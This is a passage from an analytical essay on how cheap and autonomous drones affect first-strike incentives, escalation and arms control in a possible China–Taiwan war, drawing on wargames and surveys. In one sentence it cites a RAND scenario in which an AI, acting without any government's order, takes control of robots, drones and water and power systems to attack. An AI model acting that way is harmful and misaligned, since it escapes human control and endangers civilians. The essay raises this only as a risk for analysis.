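| China destroys half before launch, and only a tenth get through and hit | 2 or 3 |

Roughly a tenth of propeller drones have been getting past Ukraine's defenses, so one-half may be too optimistic. More might get through in the strait, because ships cannot reload their interceptors there and Ukraine's crews have had years of practice. Decoys would also reduce the drones' effect. China plans to surround its amphibious ships with militia boats and false radar targets, and a drone that attacks the first ship it finds may well hit a fishing boat.

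Taiwan would not have to sink the whole fleet to disrupt an invasion. By one estimate that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite, the Chinese navy's amphibious ships can land 19,000 troops in a single trip. The Allies landed more than 156,000 on the first day in Normandy. Eight trips without losses would deliver 152,000. If the fleet lost a tenth of its remaining ships, with the troops aboard, on the way in on each trip, about 97,000 would arrive. If it lost three-tenths, about 42,000 would. Disabling one ship on the first trip therefore reduces the total as much as disabling several later, and even a week of repairs could ruin the schedule. China also plans to use civilian ships, but most of those would need a secure place to unload.

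Bad weather hampers both sides. Small boats and quadcopters struggle in wind and waves, but landing craft do too, so China would want calm seas. It might still choose a day just rough enough to ground most of the small drones.

Ukraine's success in the Black Sea supports only part of the plan, because missiles did much of the damage there. Pettyjohn and Campbell do include missiles, which by their figures cause three-quarters of the damage in a mixed attack. The drones help partly by making the fleet use up its interceptors first.

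### A first strike from inside Taiwan

In *Why Recent Surprise Attacks Against Russia and Iran Should Worry Taiwan*, Hunzeker and Yu (2025) describe how China could use the methods of the June 2025 raids against Taiwan. They think Taiwan is more exposed than Russia or Iran was. Hunzeker directs a program at George Mason University that monitors Taiwan's security, and Yu is a retired Taiwanese naval officer.

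Drones hidden in Taiwan would be hard to spot, because almost 40,000 cargo ships call at its ports each year and Chinese delivery companies already run trucks there. Chinese espionage adds to the risk. In 2024 prosecutors charged 43 serving or retired members of Taiwan's armed forces with spying for China, about two-thirds of everyone charged with that offence. A former head of military intelligence estimates that more than 5,000 Chinese agents live on the island. Chinese intelligence has also cultivated criminal gangs.

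Hunzeker and Yu worry most about command. Taiwan's military is rigid and top-heavy, so they fear many units would wait for orders if China killed or cut off the senior leadership. In their scenario, China announces a large exercise during a crisis. Taiwan and the United States see no landing fleet and conclude they have time. Then Chinese agents assassinate leaders, hackers and spies shut down power and communications, and thousands of drones emerge from containers to destroy radars, fighter jets and coastal missile launchers. Chinese aircraft and airborne troops follow within hours.

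The paper leaves open whether China is planning anything like this and whether the 2025 raids will prove overhyped. The scenario is much more ambitious than either raid. Ukraine needed 18 months to place 117 drones, while this attack would use thousands, along with assassins, gangs and hackers, all on the same day. If China had 50 hiding places and each had a 2 percent chance of discovery, the chance that all 50 would stay secret would be about 36 percent. One discovery would not necessarily expose the rest, but it could put Taiwan on alert.

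Surprise would also make the attack harder to follow up. The absence of a landing fleet lulls Taiwan in the scenario, but airborne troops would soon need ammunition, fuel and reinforcements. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that an army marching on Taipei would need far more supplies than aircraft could carry. Satellites would detect the ships if China assembled them beforehand, but waiting would give Taiwan's surviving forces days or weeks to recover. A drone attack from within would be most dangerous if Taiwan's government collapsed at once, much as Russia expected Ukraine's to in 2022.

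China could narrow the gap by using exercises as cover. According to The Diplomat, one of its aircraft carriers came within 24 nautical miles (about 44 kilometers) of Taiwan in April 2025. That is inside the outer layer of the hellscape. The more often Chinese fleets come that close in peacetime, the less warning their arrival gives of an attack.

Most of what Hunzeker and Yu recommend would also strengthen denial. They want rehearsed plans for replacing dead or missing leaders, fewer large and expensive weapons, independent teams that look for weak points, and a volunteer force trained to resist an occupation. A surprise attack would gain China much less if it still faced a long fight after killing Taiwan's leaders.

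### American bases and the pressure on both sides

Chinese interest in attacking early is much older than cheap drones. *China's PLA Sees Value in Pre-emptive Strike Strategy* (2003), a US Defense Department article, summarized a Pentagon report that described Chinese doctrine as stressing "surprise, deception and pre-emption" in a possible war over Taiwan. Later Chinese military writings urge commanders to seize the initiative early in a war. They also require military action to serve political goals, so the leadership would not automatically approve a strike that would help the armed forces.

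American forces in the region are tempting targets. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific* reports that Chinese analysts have noted how few hardened hangars protect American strategic aircraft. China built more than 400 aircraft shelters in a decade, while the United States added 22 in the Indo-Pacific. The war with Iran has also depleted the stock of interceptors that would defend American bases.

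*Fear the First Strike*, an essay published by The Scholar's Stage in about 2021, argues that this vulnerability gives both countries a motive to attack first. Ships cannot dig in as defenders on land can, and a fleet that finds and hits the enemy first may face little return fire. The essay extends this reasoning to radars, satellites and command posts, which may be impossible to replace once a war has started. It cites a 2017 model by Thomas Shugart and Javier Gonzalez in which Chinese missiles reach Japan in less than seven minutes. In the model, the first salvo sinks every American ship in harbor at Yokosuka and craters the runways that American forces use in Japan, and later salvos destroy the stranded aircraft.

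An American commander who expected such an attack would have reason to strike Chinese launchers, sensors and headquarters first. Chinese leaders would know this, which is the reciprocal fear Schelling described. But the essay lists good reasons to doubt the model. The missiles might perform worse than it assumes, and the United States could scatter its aircraft during a crisis. China would also have to save missiles for Japanese and Taiwanese targets. Iran's attacks on Gulf bases did little to slow American air operations, although China has far more missiles than Iran had.

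China also has a political reason to leave American bases alone, because bombing them would bring the United States into the war. An analysis in War on the Rocks notes that Taiwan would struggle to resist by itself, so Beijing has studied how to keep the United States out. Suppose China's losses would be 80 points if it fought American forces at full strength, 50 if it fought them after a surprise attack, and zero if it avoided fighting them. China would do better by attacking the bases only if it thought the chance of American intervention was already above 50/80, or about 63 percent. If shelters and dispersal weakened the surprise attack so that China still lost 70 points, the chance would have to exceed about 88 percent.

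Doubts about American support therefore make an invasion of Taiwan look easier, but they also give China less reason to bomb Okinawa at the start. Goldstein (2025) suggests in *Target Taiwan* that China might try to take the island before the United States could gather enough forces to defend it. China would then be relying on speed rather than on disarming American forces.

Cheap drones threaten American bases less than missiles do. A Shahed-type drone would take more than three hours to fly from mainland China to Okinawa, enough time for many aircraft to take off if radars detected it. A drone hidden near the runway would arrive in minutes, but China would have to smuggle it into Japan, where China lacks some of the advantages it has in Taiwan. Drones could still distract the defenders during a missile attack or destroy damaged aircraft afterward.

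Chinese strategists also worry that drone swarms could threaten their mobile nuclear missiles and warning radars, according to an Irregular Warfare Initiative article. The article recommends that the United States exploit this worry by publicizing drones that can find tunnels and threaten radars, so that China spends more on concrete and less on forces near Taiwan. That shift in spending is speculative, and the policy could backfire by making China more nervous about its warning radars before a possible crisis.

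### Which drones help which side

Range largely determines whether a drone steadies the situation or adds to the temptation to attack.

| Weapon | Range | What it can reach | Use in a surprise attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person-view drone on Taiwan's coast | About 5 km | Landing craft and troops at the beach | None against the mainland |
| Medium-range attack drone on Taiwan | 50–100 km | Ships in the nearer half of the strait | None against the mainland |
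| Long-range attack drone on Taiwan | 300 km or more | The whole strait, Chinese ports and coastal airfields | Considerable |
| Explosive boat from Taiwan | 750 km, ideally | The whole strait and Chinese ports | Considerable |
| Small drones hidden near a base | A few kilometers | Parked aircraft, radars and launchers | Very high |

Even a million first-person-view drones in Taiwan would give China no reason to fear a surprise attack, because the drones are useless until Chinese troops approach the shore. Pettyjohn and Campbell want longer-range drones that can launch from all over Taiwan, take indirect routes and wait for targets. But a drone that can fly 300 kilometers can also reach an invasion fleet in port, where the ships are stationary and close together. If Taiwan saw the fleet loading, it would have a strong reason to strike before the ships left, and China would have a reason to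 destroy the drones first.

Long-range drones are still worth having, because without them a Chinese fleet could cross most of the strait unharmed. Slow drones are also poor weapons for disarming China. Taiwan might destroy some ships and aircraft with them, but it could not stop the missiles China would fire in response. The danger is greater if the United States joins in with its own missiles and bombers.

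Mines raise a similar problem of timing. Pettyjohn and Campbell advise deciding early whether to mine the approaches to likely landing beaches, because Chinese aircraft would hunt minelaying ships once war began. Mines near Taiwan's shore threaten only ships that come close, so they are about as defensive as a weapon can be. But China might read sudden minelaying as a sign that Taiwan expected war within days.

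### What wargames add

Pettyjohn and Campbell have not tested their plan in a published wargame, and they call on Taiwan to test and refine it. An earlier wargame, published by CSIS in January 2023, simulated a Chinese invasion 24 times. China failed to conquer the island in most runs, but the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and hundreds of aircraft, mostly on the ground. Those results support both the case for denial and the fear of a surprise attack on bases.

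A later CSIS game, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), let the teams use nuclear weapons. Mathematical models determined the outcome of the conventional fighting, in which China usually succeeded early and then suffered setbacks. China's amphibious fleet was especially vulnerable, and its losses between the third and fifth weeks hurt the Chinese teams badly. Teams used nuclear weapons in eight cases. In seven of them, a Chinese team used them first, gambling when it faced defeat on Taiwan. In the eighth, an American team used them first because it wrongly believed that it was losing.

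This is a warning for supporters of denial. A defense that persuades China not to sail makes war less likely, but if China underestimates the defense and loses its fleet a month into the war, it could become as desperate as the teams that used nuclear weapons. Players in a game do not bear the consequences of a nuclear war, so the numbers are weak evidence of how likely real leaders would be to gamble. But the result suggests that Taiwan gains from letting China see how strong its defenses are before a war, even if it keeps their locations secret. Pettyjohn and Campbell similarly want Taiwan to publish an unclassified review of its plans for drones.

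### What Taiwan has in late 2026

Most of the hellscape is still on order or awaiting funding. In May 2026 Taiwan's opposition-controlled legislature cut the items supporting domestic industry from a special defense budget (Liao, 2026, *Taiwan revives NT$210 billion drone procurement plan amid industry hopes and concerns*). It also capped the budget at NT$780 billion, instead of the NT$1.25 trillion the government had requested (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support*). The government then proposed a separate drone bill covering coastal surveillance drones, coastal attack drones and small explosive boats.

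Lawmakers instead passed an opposition version in August. Taipei Times' *President promulgates defense autonomy legislation* (2026) reports that it provides NT$240 billion (about $7.6 billion) over six years. The government had proposed NT$210 billion over five, but the money in the opposition version has to come through the annual budget. Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *New drone act could slow Taiwan military procurement* (2026) expect yearly negotiations to cause delays. A lawmaker from a smaller opposition party replied that long contracts would lock the military into outdated drones. His concern is reasonable, since Ukraine's experience shows how fast a drone can lose its value, but manufacturers are less likely to build larger factories if they don't know next year's budget.

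By November the navy was preparing to buy more than 1,300 explosive boats for almost NT$30 billion, or about $700,000 each. It had not yet asked for bids, though it might by the end of the year (Liao (2026), in *Taiwan-US teams target Navy unmanned boat tender*). If each attack took ten boats and half of the attacks succeeded, 1,300 boats would sink 65 ships. That would seriously threaten an invasion, but the purchase is still only planned. One Taiwanese company, Thunder Tiger, has shown a boat that can carry out missions autonomously with American software (Liao (2026), in *Thunder Tiger calls for budget clarity as Taiwan pushes uncrewed surface vessel*).

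Money for the flying drones is less of a constraint than the political fight suggests. Disabling 100 ships at 40 drones each would take 4,000 drones. At $35,000 apiece, they would cost $140 million, about a ninth of one year's funding under the new act, and Taiwan could afford them even at three times the price. Production is a harder problem, as Pettyjohn and Campbell put Taiwan's output at 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, against a goal of 180,000 by 2028.

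Public schedules are less informative about the American and Chinese programs. In mid-2025 The Diplomat expected the first American hellscape drones to be operational that August and China's Jiu Tian, a jet-powered aircraft that releases smaller drones, to begin operating in June. Those plans don't show how many of either are in service now. The American copy of the Shahed works and is roughly the right kind of weapon, but its warhead weighs about 18 kilograms, and Pettyjohn and Campbell want 50 to 100 kilograms for attacking ships.

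Even a full delivery would not be enough if Taiwan stored the drones badly. If it kept 4,000 long-range drones in ten depots and Chinese spies had located nine, a surprise missile attack could leave 400, enough to disable about ten ships on Pettyjohn and Campbell's assumptions. If Taiwan spread the same drones over 400 trucks, barns and garages and China found a quarter of them, 3,000 drones would survive, enough for 75 ships.

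How Taiwan controls its drones matters as much as how it stores them. If the crews need permission from one headquarters, or all depend on the same network, China can stop most of the drones without finding them. Letting local commanders fire as soon as a Chinese fleet came within 80 kilometers would remove the need for permission, but it could start a war by mistake. The carrier group that came within about 44 kilometers in April 2025 was on an exercise, and a commander with that authority could have fired on it. A safer rule would let crews fire on their own only after China had attacked Taiwan or landing craft had approached the shore.

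China could also avoid the hellscape by blockading Taiwan, seizing a small outlying island or bombarding the main one without landing. The plan does little to stop a distant blockade, although Pettyjohn and Campbell note that only an invasion would assure Chinese control. Making invasion harder may therefore leave China with slower kinds of pressure, which at least allow more time to negotiate.

### Attacking before the drones arrive

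The Diplomat describes a "capability window paradox," in which Taiwan's purchases tempt China to start a preventive war before they are complete. The Diplomat expected Taiwan's drone forces to reach their peak in about 2025 or 2026, so the temptation should have been strongest around then, but China did not attack. This is only modest evidence against the argument, partly because Taiwan's program fell so far behind that the window stayed open.

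The prospect of a better-armed Taiwan gives China no reason to attack early unless its leaders already prefer war to peace. Suppose they value a successful invasion at 100, a failed one at −150 and continued peace at 0. They would then need a better than 60 percent chance of success to prefer war. If they put the chance at 50 percent today and 30 percent once Taiwan has its drones, they would have no reason to attack now or later. If they put it at 70 percent today, they would have reason to attack before the drones arrive, but they would also have had reason to attack if Taiwan had bought nothing.

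The result changes if China's leaders think that peace means losing Taiwan for good. If they value that outcome at −50, they would prefer war at any chance of winning above 40 percent. A leader who sees a 50 percent chance today, but expects it to fall to 30 percent in a few years as the drones on order arrive, would do better to attack today. The buildup is therefore most dangerous when China believes that Taiwan is moving toward permanent separation, and reassuring China about this could do as much for stability as any weapon.

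China's forces are also improving, which gives Beijing a reason to wait if they are improving faster than Taiwan's drone force. Xi Jinping has told the military to be ready to invade by 2027, but that is a readiness benchmark, not a date for war. The American interceptor shortage gives Beijing a reason to attack early.

An invasion also takes a long time to prepare, and Taiwan could respond to the preparations by speeding up its purchases. If it already has the factories, parts and trained crews, Taiwan can produce small drones much faster than China can assemble an invasion fleet. First-person-view drones and their operators are useful in the week they arrive, and they don't threaten the mainland. Buying them first would make an early attack less attractive while Taiwan waits years for its boats and long-range drones.

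## What autonomy adds to cheapness and numbers

Most of the drones used over Ukraine, the Gulf and Kashmir either had a pilot or flew to coordinates that a person had entered. The damage they did is therefore good evidence about the effects of cheapness and numbers but weak evidence about the effects of autonomy. The effect of autonomy is what would change if software replaced a person steering each weapon, while the weapons, their price and their numbers stayed the same.

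Writers on the subject often don't compare autonomous weapons with remotely piloted ones. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, warns that the speed, precision and low human risk of autonomous weapons could give a state a reason to strike first, but it cites only one position paper for this claim. A remotely piloted drone is already precise, and it already keeps human risk low because its pilot sits far from the target.

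### How autonomous today's weapons are

Narrow forms of autonomy are common. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites at least 24 models of loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, in 16 countries. India used one of the oldest, the radar-hunting Harpy, against Pakistan in May 2025, so a weapon able to pick its own targets has already been used in a conflict between nuclear powers. But a radar emits a signal, which makes it much easier to recognize than a missile launcher under a net.

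Weapons that search for and attack people or vehicles are harder to assess. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes Turkey's Kargu-2 as able to do this to people on its own. The drone has flown in Libya, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used such modes in combat without human oversight. In Ukraine, autonomy usually takes the form of terminal guidance, and a person still chooses the target.

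In November 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* described swarming, in which drones coordinate among themselves, as "not yet a fully mature class of technology." The best-documented swarms in combat are still the Ukrainian groups of three to eight drones reported in 2025. Computing power is probably not the main obstacle to larger swarms, since the V-Bat, an American drone built to swarm, runs on a small Nvidia module released in 2023. Much of the remaining work is in software, so a force that flies its drones one by one today could gain the ability to swarm without buying new ones.

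### More drones at once, and less use for jamming

A pilot usually flies one drone at a time. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 drones but only 200 pilots, and the defender can stop 150 drones before it has to reload. The pilots attack in five waves, and 50 drones get through each time, or 250 in all. If the drones fly themselves, all 1,000 can arrive together and 850 get through.

Autonomy's advantage is smaller against fixed targets. Russia's largest raid in November 2026 involved 707 drones, but they did not each need a pilot, because a Shahed can fly to stored coordinates. Smarter software adds most against targets that move, such as ships and mobile launchers.

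A government planning a single surprise attack could also train more pilots, though that would make the plan harder to keep secret. If each pilot had one chance in 1,000 of giving the plan away, the chance of a leak would be 11 percent with 117 pilots and 63 percent with 1,000. Commanders could reduce the risk by not naming the target until the day of the attack.

Jamming is a stronger reason for autonomy. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* treats fully autonomous weapons as necessary for defending the island where jamming makes communication impossible. Ukraine and Russia avoid jamming at short range by steering drones through a fiber-optic cable that unspools behind them, but no cable reaches across the Taiwan Strait. Autonomy protects drones from a jammer that can stop all those using the same radio link, but it creates a new shared weakness, because a good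 decoy may fool every drone that runs the same software.

Drones that still work when jammed can make a crisis more stable, because they help the victim of a surprise attack too. In the earlier example, two states each have 100 parked aircraft and 500 hidden drones, and each side loses 30 points in a war plus one for every aircraft destroyed on its side. Suppose whichever side strikes first can then jam the other's drones.

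| The victim's surviving drones | Loss from striking first | Loss from being struck first | Strike if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need a radio link | 30 | 71 | 0.42 |
| Can fly without one | 71 | 71 | 1 |

In the second row, autonomy removes the whole incentive to preempt. But the drones still need a launch order, and either automating that order or leaving it to local commanders could start a war by mistake.

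### Less time to decide

American writers call combat too fast for people to control "hyperwar," and Chinese writers call it "battlefield singularity." The Center for a New American Security's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warns that competition could push armed forces toward such combat even if they would rather keep people in charge. Horowitz and colleagues add that a government afraid of losing a war quickly may escalate sooner, possibly to nuclear weapons.

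Autonomy can speed up finding a target and approving an attack, but it does not make the drone fly faster. If a person needs five minutes to find a launcher on video and two to get permission to attack, and the drone needs three minutes to arrive, the attack takes ten minutes. Software that did the first two steps instantly would cut it to three. The difference matters a great deal to the launcher's crew, but less to a president deciding whether to retaliate, who can wait as long as enough of the country's forces will survive. Exposed forces therefore put more pressure on leaders than fast software does.

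Automation can also give commanders more time to decide. A Phalanx gun on a warship can fire at an incoming missile by itself, so the captain does not have to attack a suspicious launcher first to protect the ship. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that software that sorts through large amounts of sensor data could reassure leaders that no surprise attack was under way. If the other side knew its preparations would be visible, it would have less reason to try one.

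Leaders would have to trust the system in a crisis, but attacks are too rare to test it properly. A system that had gone 1,000 days without a false alarm could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent a day, or about one a year. Its peacetime record would also be a poor guide to its performance in a crisis, when both sides were moving forces in unfamiliar ways. Horowitz and colleagues worry that years of good performance would lead people to trust such a system too much.

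No war has yet reached a pace that people could not follow, so both the fear and the reassurance rest mainly on argument.

### When automated forces react to each other

A "flash war" would be a fight that two automated forces started or widened before anyone could stop them. The name recalls the flash crash of May 2010, when computer trading helped drive American share prices down and back up within about half an hour. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the dangers that analysts commonly expect from military AI. A 2023 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, distinguishes accidental escalation, which begins with something nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act provokes the other side more than expected.

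Suppose a drone fires once by mistake, and each side's software fires an average of 1.5 shots in reply to each one. By the sixth reply, one side is firing about 11 shots. If each reply takes ten seconds, the exchange reaches that point within a minute, before either government can telephone the other. If a person has to approve each reply and takes ten minutes, it takes an hour. But if each side fires an average of only 0.8 shots in reply, the exchange ends after about five shots in total, however fast the replies are. A cautious rule for returning fire can therefore limit escalation more than a slow one, provided both sides adopt it.

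Distance also slows the exchange, because a drone flying at 180 kilometers per hour needs half an hour to cover 90 kilometers, which gives people time to intervene. The danger is greatest where rival forces already operate close together. CNAS lists the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz as places where drones have been involved in dangerous incidents. A human officer there can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war," which machines could not do in 2021. AI models have since become much better at interpreting such instructions, but cheap drones run far simpler software than those models.

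Wong, Yurchak and colleagues tested some of these ideas in a wargame for RAND, published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players signaled resolve through the autonomous settings they chose for their systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. They called their work exploratory. One game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether human control of the same weapons would have prevented it.

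One suggestion is to study past cases in which automated weapons hit the wrong target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, highly automated Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Nobody retaliated, because the victims were on the same side. A similar mistake over the Taiwan Strait could kill a Chinese pilot, and China might retaliate.

Some newer games put AI in the place of national leaders. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) used AI players in a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and concluded that nobody yet knows what makes such players escalate. A War on the Rocks commentary on Kenneth Payne's similar nuclear simulations cautioned against treating them as proof that AI will inevitably make crises more dangerous. These games are more relevant to AI that advises presidents than to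 drones, whose software does not choose a country's strategy.

Governments might also automate because an opponent may take a threat more seriously if nobody can call it off. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to help. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones. The study also found some evidence, though inconsistent, that automated threats were more credible or effective than threats that left the decision to people. Members of the public, but not the politicians, thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. A state could try the same tactic with drones by announcing that they would launch automatically if a fleet crossed a certain line, but it would give up the chance to correct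 a mistake.

### Who launched the attack

An autonomous drone has no crew to capture and may have no control signal to trace. If its parts are also widely sold, the victim may retaliate against the wrong country or not at all. Horowitz and colleagues describe a "catalytic" version of this danger, in which a third country hacks one side's autonomous weapon during a limited war and uses it to attack the other side's most sensitive targets.

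The best-known dispute of this kind followed the drone and missile attack on Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais in September 2019. The Houthis claimed responsibility, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. Saudi officials displayed the wreckage within days, but United Nations investigators took until January 2020 to report that the Houthis had not launched the attack. Neither these weapons nor the drones that Pakistan denied sending in May 2025 needed advanced autonomy to cause confusion about who launched them.

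In a crisis, a government may not wait for investigators. Suppose it sees a 90 percent chance, or odds of 9 to 1, that its main rival launched an unexplained attack. Wreckage made from parts that anyone can buy leaves that estimate unchanged. If investigators then recover a flight log whose contents would be five times as likely if someone else were responsible, the odds fall to 9 to 5, or 64 percent. An autonomous drone may help investigators because it has to carry maps or images of its targets, which a piloted drone does not need.

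Anonymity is of little use in a disarming first strike, because the attacker has to follow up with aircraft, ships or troops, and the victim will see whose they are. Anonymity is more useful for harassment, or for a third party that wants two rivals to fight. A recent RAND scenario involves an AI in control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. If no government had ordered the attack, threats of retaliation could not have deterred it.

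### Fewer soldiers at risk

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons will make wars easier to start. They assume, generously, that the weapons obey the basic rules of war and harm no more civilians than soldiers would. Even so, a government that sends machines loses fewer of its own people, faces less opposition at home and may fight more often. A stronger country could invade a weaker one at little political risk, and the victim, with few enemy soldiers to attack, might turn to terrorism. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also predict more small clashes between equally strong countries, which could grow into larger wars. Because more capable weapons make these problems worse, they call for new policies as well as better engineering.

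The threshold formula supports part of their argument. In the starting case, where a government got −60 for striking first and −100 for being struck first, the threshold was 60 percent. If machines saved it 20 points of losses however the war began, the values would be −40 and −80, and the threshold would fall to 50 percent. It would fall because war would be less terrible compared with peace, even though the gap between striking first and being struck first would still be 40 points.

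Autonomy is only part of the cause, however, because cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers out of danger. The United States had seven service members killed in action during four months of fighting Iran in 2026, and it did much of that fighting with crewed aircraft and missiles. Autonomy would make a bigger difference if machines could take and hold ground without infantry. In Ukraine, human losses have been enormous despite the use of drones. A major power can also retaliate against cities, so keeping soldiers away from the front does not keep a country's people safe.

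Losing machines may also provoke less anger than losing people. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether losing a crew changes the response. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance plane. Four teams were told that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed aircraft and all four people aboard had died.

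| | Lost a drone | Lost a crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 4 | 3 |
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to enter Katunia to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |

If the type of aircraft had made no difference, all three strikes would have fallen in the crewed group by chance only once in 35 times. The discussions also differed. One drone team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator," while an Army colonel on another team said after the loss of a crew that "the gloves are off." Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who also chose milder responses on average when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the pilot survived.

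This is the best experimental evidence that drones can calm a crisis, but it covers a narrow case. The teams lost one unarmed, remotely piloted aircraft. A country that lost its bombers to a thousand drones would react to that loss and to any deaths, and would take little comfort from the attacker's lack of casualties. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks on drones to bring stronger responses. Another of his wargames suggested that players are more willing to shoot at a drone if they expect no retaliation.

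His later work combines the two effects. The Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk about his book, summarizes his view that drones make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. He cites studies, including Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, that find Americans more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. These studies mostly compare drones with crewed aircraft, so they do not isolate the effect of autonomy.

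Newer experiments come closer. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) varied the degree of autonomy in three surveys of Americans about support for force, trust in the weapons and blame for civilian deaths. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a 2026 study of several countries, points out that earlier experiments often used terrorist targets, which may have inflated support. People might feel very differently about a war with China. Unease about machines that kill without human control could also make it harder to win public support for a war fought with autonomous weapons than for one fought with piloted drones.

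Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that governments send autonomous weapons into combat only alongside a significant human presence. This would preserve the political consequences of going to war, but it asks leaders to risk soldiers' lives partly to restrain themselves. A government under attack would have good reason to refuse.

### Counting drones and inspecting software

Arms control works best when each side can check what the other has. From 1988, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where a banned missile was too large to take out unnoticed. Small drones are harder to track, because one fits in a backpack and Ukraine can make millions a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring the production of robots and their components, using financial data and occasional inspections. That might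 reveal a surge in output, but it would not show where the drones went.

Drones are easy to hide in ordinary shipping containers. If 20 containers in a port held drones, customs officers who opened 2 percent of all containers at random would have a 33 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. Opening 10 percent would raise the chance to 88 percent but disrupt trade much more.

Inspectors can count drones more easily than they can check their software. A drone that waits for a pilot's command and one that attacks by itself may be physically identical, and an update can turn the first into the second after the inspectors leave. Restricting chips would not help much. The module in the V-Bat performs 100 trillion operations a second, far below the 2023 American export limit of 4,800 trillion, and similar chips run civilian robots.

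One proposed solution is to build the check into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices that could verify what a military system's chips are doing or enforce an agreed rule. A device that only verified compliance would be least useful in a crisis, because its owner could switch off verification at any moment. Enforcement would give a stronger guarantee, but a state would have to let the devices restrict its own weapons and trust that its rival had no weapons without them.

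Rules on human control face the same difficulty. The advocacy group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2014, and by 2020 at least 30 countries had called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to agree on levels of autonomy and disclose how much human oversight their weapons have. They complain that "human-in-the-loop" can now mean someone pressing a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. An outsider can't easily tell that person from one who studies each target.

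Such rules can still be worth adopting without verification, because a country benefits when its own weapons do not start a fight by mistake. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that participants in a tabletop exercise by CNAS and the Hoover Institution thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China refused to agree or broke its word.

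Human control does much less to reassure a rival that fears a deliberate first strike, since people can order one. To reassure that rival, governments need limits that others can observe, such as keeping long-range drones away from a border or announcing large exercises in advance. A rule requiring a live radio link to every weapon could make a first strike more tempting, because an attacker could jam the links the victim needs to retaliate. Requiring a person to approve the launch, the type of target and the area of attack would still prevent drones from starting a war on their own, but it would avoid much of that problem because they could finish the mission without a link.
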